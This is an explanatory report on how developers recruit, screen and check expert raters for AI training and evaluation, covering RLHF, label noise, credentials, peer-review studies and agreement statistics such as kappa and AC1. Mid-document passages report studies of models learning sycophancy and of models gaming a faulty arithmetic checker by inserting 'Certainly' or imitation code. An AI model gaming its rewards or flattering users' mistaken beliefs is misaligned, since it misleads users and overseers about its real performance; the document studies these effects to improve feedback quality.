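# Screening and Certifying Human Raters for High-Stakes AI Feedback

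## Who rates AI output in high-stakes fields, and what are the ratings used for?

Companies that build large language models pay people to judge what the models write. Almost anyone can rate casual conversation, but in medicine, law and computer security, a lay reader often cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible bad one. Developers and researchers therefore turn to doctors, lawyers and security specialists, whose ratings shape how a model behaves and help people decide whether its output is safe to use.

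In a typical medical task, the rater is a physician who reads a case in which a generalist physician has written to a specialist for advice about a patient. The rater grades each action the generalist might take next, such as ordering a urine culture or starting five days of the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) from 100 real consultations like this. Twenty-nine physicians graded 4,249 possible actions, and each action received three grades.

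A legal task might be to revise the indemnification clause in a warrant agreement so that it favours the client more. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model produce work of this kind at three levels of quality, then asked 51 practising lawyers either to pick the better of two drafts or to award points to each one. The lawyers had a median of ten years in practice.

In the security task, Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and has engaged six outside firms to check the results. A specialist reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is real, judges its severity and writes a report for the software's maintainers. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings and the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them.

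### Forms of rating

Choosing between two answers is the quickest form of rating. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 1.9 minutes to choose and 4.7 minutes to give a score. Choosing needs no written criteria, so it suits work whose quality is easier to recognise than to define, but it leaves no record of why the rater preferred one answer.

A rubric lists criteria and the points each one adds or subtracts. In law, for example, an answer might gain points for naming the governing provision and lose points for inventing a case. Scoring against a rubric leaves a record of which criteria an answer met, which anyone can check later. But the rater can credit only what the rubric's author anticipated.

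In harm grading, raters judge what would happen if somebody followed the advice. Wu and colleagues' physicians graded both the harm of doing something inappropriate and the harm of leaving out something necessary. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors the researchers found in AI systems, so a rater who only looks for mistakes in the text would miss most of them.

Correcting an answer is the slowest form of feedback, but it yields the most information because the rater supplies what the model should have produced. Early in its bug-finding work, Anthropic had its own security researchers validate each vulnerability and write the patches by hand, then brought in outside specialists as the volume grew.

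### From a rating to a trained model

Developers usually use ratings to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the steps. Raters rank several answers, and the developer combines their judgments to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its answers earn higher scores, so raters influence many answers they never see.

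The reward model needs a rule that links its scores to the raters' choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, write in this form:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and only the gap between them matters. If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to choose either answer. If A scores 1 point higher, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2.2 points higher, about 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

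Rubrics can enter training more directly, with the points an answer earns becoming its reward. An automated judge (an AI model that rates other models' output) usually assigns the points, because training needs more scores than people could supply. Experts then contribute the criteria. Yang and colleagues point out that much of this work assumes rubrics derived from reference answers are about as informative as rubrics from domain experts. They consider this an open question in fields such as law, where experts also dispute the reference answers.

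### Ratings as evidence for decisions

Ratings are also relevant to decisions about which models to release. Wu and colleagues found that models' advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for a hypothetical doctor who did nothing. If a developer refused to release any medical model with a rate above, say, 5%, it would be basing that decision on ratings from 29 physicians.

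Developers also cite ratings when they defend such decisions in public. Anthropic reported that its security contractors and its Mythos model agreed 89% of the time on how severe the model's findings were. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that nobody outside the company knew how often the model had flagged sound code as vulnerable. This is a good objection, because agreement on the severity of real bugs doesn't measure false alarms. Anthropic's dashboard has since partly addressed it by reporting that the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed.

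The remaining use of these ratings is to check an automated judge before trusting it with thousands of cases. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security independently labelled 50 findings without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other every time, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs on 48. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The researchers also checked every match the judge had accepted across the whole evaluation and found one false acceptance.

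### Random error and systematic error

Suppose 90% of sound judgments favour answer A over answer B, and fatigue or misclicks then flip a quarter of all labels at random. Three quarters of the 90% for A stay unchanged, which gives 67.5%. A quarter of the 10% for B flip to A, which adds 2.5%, so the observed share for A is 70%.

A still correctly ranks first, as it would at any flip rate below one half, but the gap between the Bradley-Terry scores has shrunk from about 2.2 to 0.85. A's lead over an even split has fallen from 40 percentage points to 20, so the developer needs at least four times as many labels to establish that lead with the same confidence.

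Afsharrad and colleagues tested this kind of damage on a real reward model. They used HelpSteer2, a public set of human preferences on a seven-step scale from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other. They replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the scale, trained the model on the result, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Average accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter replaced, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters, and 53.2% with all of them, which is close to guessing. Replacing half the labels reverses only about a fifth of the preferences, because a random label often favours the correct answer by chance. Scores in single categories varied erratically (reasoning fell to 61.9% at half and recovered to 72.4% at three quarters), so the overall trend is more reliable than any one figure.

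The same researchers tested a condition they call "systematic shift", which barely reduced the model's performance. The name could mislead because the errors had no consistent direction. Each affected label was equally likely to move one step up or one step down.

An error is systematic, in the sense used here, when it consistently pushes ratings in the same direction. Suppose that, of the two answers, B is wrong but confidently worded, while A is right but hedged. If half the raters always pick the more confidently worded answer and the rest judge soundly, A's share drops to 45% and B wins. Collecting ten thousand more labels from the same mix of raters would only measure that 45% more precisely.

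Raters do mistake assertiveness for accuracy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the errors that crowdworkers and more expert annotators marked in model answers written in more and less assertive styles. The crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more and caught fewer factual errors in them. In the least assertive answers, they marked more factual errors than in the ordinary answers, while the experts marked fewer. Length also sways raters, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the common sources of error in preference data.

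In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain mathematically why such a bias survives any amount of data. They define sycophancy as a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, and assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them perfectly. They pair every answer that endorses the mistake with every answer that corrects it, convert the raters' preferences into Bradley-Terry score gaps, and average the gaps. If the average favours endorsement, the reward model will too, and even light training to raise its scores will make the language model more sycophantic. The average depends on how strong the preferences are as well as how frequent, so one pairing in which 99% of raters favour the correction cancels about eleven in which 60% favour the endorsement.

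They then used publicly available reward models to score 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies per prompt. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The experiment did not examine the people who had labelled the models' training data, so the link to rater bias rests on the theory.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to trained models in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small language models on arithmetic, using an automatic checker whose errors they controlled. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved in a single attempt after training.

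| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The last two rows differ because each word came with different habits. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it in front of mostly correct working, while models rewarded for "python" learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. The error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, and a fault that was rare at first could still ruin a model. Using a perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the milder cases, but preventing the collapse required using it on half of the steps.

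That experiment used no human raters, and a panel of experts is unlikely to share a habit as rigid as a keyword rule. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it. Still, the result suggests that judging raters by their overall error rate is risky. A panel that wrongly favours the same kind of bad answer 5% of the time could do more damage than one that makes random errors 20% of the time.

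Models differ in how much random error in their rewards they can tolerate during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. In one of them, a model scored 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems after the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of its training questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

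### Two early screening policies

Developers disagreed from the start about whether to screen raters for agreement. In 2022 OpenAI chose the labelers for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, partly by how closely their judgments matched the researchers' own. Anthropic, which trained a helpful and harmless assistant that year, did not filter its crowdworkers on agreement.

The right policy depends on what the raters are for. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for from raters who speak for the public. The first kind only need to match the designers. When raters speak for the public, their disagreement is part of the information, so screening it out defeats the purpose. Experts mostly fit neither description. A cardiologist who rates advice on a drug dose is giving evidence about a fact, and disagreeing with a software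 engineer at the developer doesn't count against the cardiologist.

Screening can also change the data a great deal. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) took existing sets of human feedback and removed raters whose own answers were highly inconsistent. This flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

### Reliability, validity and the reference standard

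Whether such a change is an improvement depends on a distinction from measurement theory. A rating is reliable if it is repeatable. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study were reliable in this sense, since their grades on appropriate and inappropriate actions fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

Validity is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". If the developer meant "emotionally supportive", that person's ratings measure the wrong thing, and repeating the question next month will not expose the problem because the rater will give the same answer.

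The legal study shows how hard it is to establish validity, even with good experts. Yang and colleagues had built the three quality levels into the drafts, so they could test which form of rating recovered the intended order. Choices between drafts did far better than rubric scores, with a mean rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). But the better drafts were also longer. When the researchers regenerated the weaker drafts to be longer than the better ones, they estimated that about two thirds of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. The experiment cannot fully separate whether the lawyers were rewarding length itself or whether a thorough legal memo has to be long.

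Scoring a rater or a model requires a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested AI models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays people who find security flaws. The reference standard was the severity score that the software vendor and the finder had agreed on. The best prompting method matched the agreed severity level on only 49.6% of reports, and every method overestimated severity on at least 45% of them. However, finders usually earn more for severe flaws, so they had a reason to push the agreed score up.

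Anthropic's programme has no single standard of this kind. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) lists separate severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the software's maintainer. The 94.2% confirmation rate assumes the firm's judgements are correct, and it includes real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic accepts that a firm may sometimes be wrong, and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to them.

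## Do credentials and training pick out good raters?

Developers seldom know in advance how well someone will rate, so they choose people by their degrees, licences and years in the job. They pay well for these credentials. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate to attorneys, and platforms such as Mercor placing doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies.

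### How developers choose experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test of models on real work from 44 occupations. Applicants to write the tasks needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those recruited had an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI found additional experts in each occupation to grade the models' work, and grading took more than an hour per comparison.

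Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, relied more on formal qualifications when it recruited 182 professionals for *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 questions in law and finance. The legal experts all held an American law degree or a foreign equivalent. The finance experts needed a master's degree, the CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience. The company also checked applicants' résumés and gave them internal tests. Each expert wrote questions and rubrics only within their own expertise, and an automated judge then used the rubrics to score the models.

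Both projects admitted only people who met the rules, so neither can show whether the rules improved the work.

Google has used a looser policy for some of its raters. Its contractor GlobalLogic employs people to rate answers from the Gemini models, and they could once skip any prompt they lacked the expertise to judge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, following a TechCrunch report, described a change in December 2024. New guidance told raters they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a specialised cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

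Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. The reply is fair about format, since raters can spot a broken table without medical training. But the rule relies on raters to know which parts they understand, and lay readers tend to think they have understood a plausible medical error.

The policy seems to have lasted. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a September 2025 Guardian investigation for which the newspaper spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One experienced rater said he still received several questions a day that he was not qualified to handle, including recent ones on astrophysics and mathematics. Another had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, though she had no expertise in the subject. The investigation did not report a return to the old rule.

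Many of these workers were well qualified, but not necessarily in the subjects they rated. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* reported that GlobalLogic's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a PhD. According to the Guardian, the firm's recruits included teachers, writers and people with master's degrees in fine arts. A fine arts degree meets the requirement but doesn't prepare a rater to judge answers about astrophysics.

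### Evidence from peer review

Scale AI's rules avoid that mismatch but are still based on the assumption that qualified people make better judges. Journals make the same assumption when they ask researchers to review manuscripts, and they have tested it for much longer.

The largest test comes from *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors score every review from 1 to 5. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) surveyed 306 of the journal's reviewers about their careers and compared the answers with the scores of 2,856 reviews over four years. Editors rated 189 reviews unsatisfactory (1 or 2), 717 satisfactory (3) and 1,950 higher (4 or 5). The reviewers' credentials varied a good deal: 61% were associate or full professors, 57% had formal training in appraising research, and 31% had a degree in epidemiology or statistics.

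Academic rank, training in appraisal and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews once the researchers had adjusted for the other traits. The predictors of an acceptable review were experience of judging grant applications and working in a university-run hospital. Reviewers at university-run hospitals had 1.85 times the odds of writing an acceptable review. Since 93% of all reviews were acceptable, that means roughly 95 acceptable reviews in 100 from university-run hospitals, against 91 from elsewhere. Members of ethics boards wrote slightly worse reviews, which nobody could explain.

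Callaham and Tercier then tested how well all the traits together predicted a review's quality. They used the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good review above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Their model scored 0.52 for telling acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones, and 0.53 for telling excellent reviews from satisfactory ones.

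Those figures look a little low. The university-hospital effect alone should give an area of about 0.58 if those reviewers wrote a typical share of the reviews, though even that would be a poor basis for hiring.

The four earlier studies that Callaham and Tercier summarise have little in common except the finding that seniority doesn't help. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, Stossel (1985) found that high-ranking reviewers known as leaders in their field were the least likely to write good reviews and refused the most requests. Black and colleagues (1998) found that *BMJ* reviewers did better if they were under 40 or had trained in epidemiology or statistics, but these traits explained only 2% of the variation in quality. Kliewer and colleagues (2005) found that review scores at a radiology journal fell with the reviewer's age.

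Evans and colleagues (1993) reported much stronger predictors of review quality. They estimated that a reviewer had an 87% chance of writing a good review if the reviewer was under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the paper. A reviewer with none of these characteristics had a 7% chance. But only 4% of reviewers had all four, and only working at a top institution resembles a credential. Knowing the editor is also a suspect predictor when editors score the reviews, because they may give higher scores to people they know.

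### Trials of reviewer training

If a CV can't identify good reviewers, a journal might try to train them. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) summarise several earlier attempts at *Annals* in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* Attendees liked the workshops, but their reviews did not improve. Sending reviewers the editor's score with brief written feedback made no difference either.

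Over four years, Houry and colleagues randomly assigned each new reviewer either to the journal's standard written materials or to the same materials plus a mentor from the top 5% of its reviewers. For each of the newcomer's first three reviews, the mentor reviewed the same manuscript and the two discussed it by email or phone. Across those reviews, the 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 out of 5 and the 22 others averaged 3.4.

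This trial was small, and its 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.6 on a five-point scale, so it could not rule out a worthwhile gain of half a point. However, scores declined over time in both groups, and faster among the mentored reviewers, so the results do not suggest that a larger trial would have found a benefit.

The *BMJ* ran a larger trial with a more concrete measure than editors' opinions. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared a workshop, a self-taught package and no training by counting the deliberate errors each reviewer found in three manuscripts, sent four to six months apart. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later analysed which errors the 607 reviewers caught and missed.

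Each manuscript contained nine major errors and five minor ones, and between 418 and 522 reviewers read each manuscript. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, they found an average of between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors. People whom a leading medical journal trusted to judge research therefore missed around two thirds of the major errors. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, so they could probably have found more. But raters who stopped early would also be a problem for a developer who needs a complete list of the errors in a model's answer.

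According to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes reform of scientific publishing, both trained groups found more major errors than the untrained group. Six months later, the advantage had gone. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, which was the right verdict on papers with nine major errors. But the trial included no sound papers, so it cannot show whether training made reviewers more perceptive or simply harsher.

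*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, combined four trials covering 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on review quality. The confidence interval was wide, the trials' results varied considerably, and all four had a high risk of bias from people dropping out. It seems that brief training has no proven lasting benefit and that nobody has properly tested long training.

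Training may do more for agreement than for accuracy. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial by Sattler and colleagues in which even a brief programme helped grant reviewers score more consistently. The reviewers scored summaries instead of full proposals, which makes the task easier. Teaching people what a score of 3 means is also much easier than teaching them to spot a flaw in a statistical analysis.

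### Two committees, one paper

The studies above rely on editors' scores or planted errors. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, instead had two separate committees judge the same papers, about a tenth of its submissions, in both 2014 and 2021. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the first experiment, which they had run as the conference's chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reported the second and compared the two.

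| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The third row is the benchmark for the second. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The real committees disagreed on 23%, which is better than chance, but not by much. Some of that disagreement was over close calls, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions the committees had marked as borderline, the rate fell to 16%.

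In 2021 the organisers randomly divided each paper's reviewers between the two committees, so a difference in credentials cannot explain the pattern. Unanimity within a committee was little protection against inconsistency, since on 24 papers both committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. The committees agreed especially poorly on which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for special prominence and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers were just as inconsistent about ethical concerns. Those on one committee flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and those on the other flagged 22, with three in common.

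Cortes and Lawrence estimated where the variation in scores came from. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + reviewer's severity + reviewer's opinion of this particular paper

Severity here means a reviewer's steady tendency to mark harder or softer than others. It accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, while the paper's quality accounted for 46%. The remaining 45% or so came from how a particular reviewer judged a particular paper. A conference can correct for severity with simple arithmetic, but it can't use a CV to predict what a reviewer will think of a given paper. Some of that 45% may still reflect expertise, because a reviewer who knows the subject will see things that others miss, and the model can't separate this from taste.

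They also checked whether high scores went to influential papers. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had essentially no correlation with later citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Citations are a crude measure, but the result suggests that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. If AI raters are similar, experts will be more useful for catching bad answers than for choosing between two decent ones.

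### The problem of pre-selected reviewers

But everyone in these studies was already a reviewer, so the studies cannot show that an unqualified person would do as well. Callaham and Tercier acknowledge this limitation. *Annals* stopped using people who regularly wrote unsatisfactory reviews, and none of the reviewers in their study were new to the journal. The journal also asked new reviewers to have published at least two papers as first author, although some newcomers in the mentoring trial had fewer.

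Statisticians call this restriction of range. When a journal admits only people with strong credentials, it removes most of the variation in credentials, and whatever remains can explain little. The standard correction shows how large the effect can be:

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation between credentials and performance among everyone who might apply, r′ is the correlation among the people admitted, and u is the spread of credentials in the admitted group as a fraction of the spread among all applicants. Suppose r is 0.6 and u is 0.3. Then r′ is only 0.22. A researcher who studied only the admitted group would conclude that credentials hardly matter, and a journal that abandoned its entry rules on that advice would lose an excellent guide to performance. Dropping people who perform badly weakens the correlation further.

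This is a strong objection to using the studies to argue against credentials altogether, but a much weaker defence of demanding more of them. The reviewers at *Annals* ranged from junior doctors to full professors, with and without statistical training, and a developer choosing among qualified applicants faces the same kind of range. Not every journal had already weeded out its poor performers, either. When the journal that Evans and colleagues studied began rating reviews, it found that only 43% of its reviewers did good or excellent work and 24% did poor or very poor work. Even there, editorial board membership, a long list of publications and a senior post did not predict review quality after adjustment.

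Measuring what a qualification is worth requires giving the same cases to people with and without it, which the peer-review studies did not do. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* comes closer by comparing crowdworkers with more expert annotators, and it found that an assertive style misled the crowdworkers more easily. That supports requiring some minimum level of expertise but doesn't show where to set it.

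### How rating AI answers differs

Journal reviewing is an imperfect model for rating AI output. Reviewers have to produce a piece of writing, which editors score partly on whether it helps them and the authors. Houry and colleagues suspect that training failed because analytical writing is so hard to teach. A rater who only has to choose between two answers, or decide whether an answer meets a criterion, has a narrower skill to learn, so training could work better.

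Many AI answers also contain details that are either right or wrong, such as a drug dose. Knowledge of the field should matter more for checking these details than for judging whether a paper is novel. The peer-review results therefore apply best to open-ended work, such as legal memos and treatment plans, where experts weigh several qualities at once.

Peer reviewers have advantages that some raters lack. Editors at *Annals* match reviewers to manuscripts by topic, whereas Google's raters could be given cancer treatment, finance and child development in the same job. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial also spent nearly two hours on each manuscript, while one GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that her limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15. Entry requirements can't give experts time to check a reference, and without that time they may do little better than amateurs.

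The most useful difference between journal reviewers and AI raters is how much work they do. The typical reviewer in Callaham and Tercier's study wrote eight reviews in four years, so an editor could wait a long time to learn whether a reviewer was any good. A full-time rater may complete eight tasks in a day. Developers can soon see a rater's work, so they have much less reason than journals to rely on a CV.

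### What a credential establishes

A degree or licence shows that its holder once met a profession's entry standard, and a background check can confirm that the person has it. Developers need both the credential and the check, since high pay gives applicants a reason to exaggerate. The credential must also match the question. For example, a cardiologist is an obvious choice to assess advice on heart failure, but a dermatologist is not.

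Credentials are much less useful for ranking the people who hold them. The peer-review studies give no reason to prefer a professor to a junior colleague, or a reviewer with 14 years' experience to one with five. Where age or length of career made a difference, younger reviewers usually did better. The minimums of four years' experience for GDPval and six for the finance side of PRBench are reasonable. Raising them would shrink the pool of raters with no known gain in accuracy.

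It is also impossible to tell from a credential how many errors somebody will catch. The *BMJ*'s reviewers were qualified to judge research and still missed most of the major flaws. Of the parts of GDPval's process, the quiz could come closest to measuring this skill, if applicants have to judge work like the work they will later see.

Callaham and Tercier concluded that journals should score every review and keep monitoring their reviewers, because journals cannot predict who will be good. García-Doval (2007) pointed out in a response letter, *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, that keeping the reviewers who have done well makes sense only if one good review predicts another, and asked for figures on this. A developer can check whether this holds for its own raters by comparing their accuracy on one batch of cases with their accuracy on the next.

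## How is agreement between raters measured?

When a developer has no answer key, the easiest check on raters is to give two of them the same cases and see how often they agree. Researchers report agreement using several statistics, and the same ratings can look good on one and poor on another.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the number of cases on which two raters gave the same judgment, divided by the number they both rated. If two doctors label 100 answers as safe or unsafe and match on 85 of them, their agreement is 85%.

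The weakness of this measure is that people can agree by luck. Two raters who each called 90% of answers safe without reading them would still agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. The raters who didn't read the answers would have a kappa of 0.

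Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010), two teams of five experienced reviewers separately judged 5,000 documents from files that Verizon had gathered for a government review of its takeover of MCI. The teams agreed on whether a document was relevant to the government's request in 70.3% of cases. But one team marked 24% of the documents as relevant and the other marked 29%, so chance alone would have produced 61% agreement, and kappa was only 0.24.

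### Which statistic suits which ratings

Cohen's kappa works only for two raters who sort the same cases into categories. The table draws on *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide for language researchers, and on *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025).

| Ratings | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
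| Two raters, ordered grades | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more raters, unordered categories, equal number of ratings per case | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any number of raters, any scale, some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores, preferably from three or more raters | Intraclass correlation |
| Two or more raters, one category much more common than the others | Gwet's AC1, alongside kappa |

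Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so "mild harm" against "moderate harm" counts as a smaller disagreement than "mild harm" against "death". The size of that credit can greatly change the agreement score. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), researchers asked 196 security professionals to score software flaws on CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale. One question was where an attacker would have to be. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% chose "network" and 30% "local". For a flaw in another program, about 60% chose "network" and almost 30% "adjacent network". Finn's coefficient, which also gives credit for near misses, was 0.33 for the Chrome flaw and 0.75 for the other, mainly because "adjacent network" is one step from "network" on the scale and "local" is two.

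Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels by comparing raters in pairs. If two of three doctors call an answer unsafe, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so that case scores one third. Po is the average score over all cases, and Pe is calculated from how often the panel uses each category overall. The measure also allows different people to rate different cases.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

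α = 1 − Do / De

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts, so alpha can be used for labels, ordered grades and numerical scores. It can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, which makes it practical for commercial work, where few raters see every case.

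The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. It has several versions, including one that measures consistency and one that measures absolute agreement. If one lawyer gives three memos 2, 4 and 6 points and a more lenient colleague gives them 4, 6 and 8, the consistency version is a perfect 1 because the lawyers rank and space the memos identically. The absolute agreement version is only 0.67 because the colleague's scores are all 2 points higher. Consistency is enough if the developer only wants to know which memo is best, but not if 6 points is a pass mark. Geijer and colleagues warn that readers cannot interpret an ICC unless the researchers say which version they used.

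Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance differently. According to the general formula in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, the chance term for two categories is:

Pe = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average share of cases that the raters put in one category. This estimate of chance agreement never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as one category becomes rare, whereas kappa's estimate grows towards 1.

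### When dangerous answers are rare

The difference between kappa and AC1 matters most in safety work, because most answers from a modern model are harmless. In the table, two doctors judge 100 answers from a balanced set and 100 from a mostly safe set, and they agree on 85 in each set.

| | Balanced set | Mostly safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 40 | 5 |
| Both say safe | 45 | 80 |
| Only the first doctor says unsafe | 7 | 7 |
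| Only the second doctor says unsafe | 8 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Agreement on unsafe answers | 84% | 40% |
| Agreement on safe answers | 86% | 91% |

In the mostly safe set, one doctor calls 12 answers unsafe and the other calls 13. For kappa, the chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.13 + 0.88 × 0.87, or 0.781, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or 0.31. For AC1, π is 0.125 and the chance agreement is 0.219, so AC1 is 0.81.

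The last two rows use a method that Roitblat and colleagues applied to their document reviewers. Agreement on unsafe answers is twice the number of answers both doctors called unsafe, divided by the total number of "unsafe" ratings the two doctors gave. In the mostly safe set, that is 10 / 25, or 40%.

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that it tends to appear once one category covers more than about 60% of cases, and recommends AC1 instead. The complaint about kappa is partly fair, because a low kappa doesn't prove that raters are incompetent. Suppose each doctor correctly judges 92% of dangerous answers and 92% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. They would produce almost exactly the balanced results if 47% of the answers were dangerous, and the mostly safe results if 5% were. Kappa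 would fall from 0.70 to 0.31 although the doctors were just as accurate.

But it does reflect a real problem. Under the same assumptions, an answer that one doctor calls unsafe would actually be unsafe 91% of the time in the balanced set but only 38% of the time in the mostly safe one. A developer who removed answers from the mostly safe set based on one doctor's opinion would remove more safe answers than unsafe ones.

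AC1 can be high even when raters have no ability to recognize unsafe answers. If two raters each called 5% of answers unsafe at random, they would agree on 90.5% of answers, and their AC1 would be about 0.90, while their kappa would be 0. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes an example in which every agreement falls in the same category, kappa is negative, and AC1 is close to the raw agreement.

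When dangerous answers are rare, an AC1 of 0.81 mostly reflects agreement that safe answers are safe. The kappa of 0.31 is a useful warning, but the most informative figure is how often one doctor agrees when the other calls an answer unsafe, which is about 40% of the time. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends a similar check of each category for larger panels.

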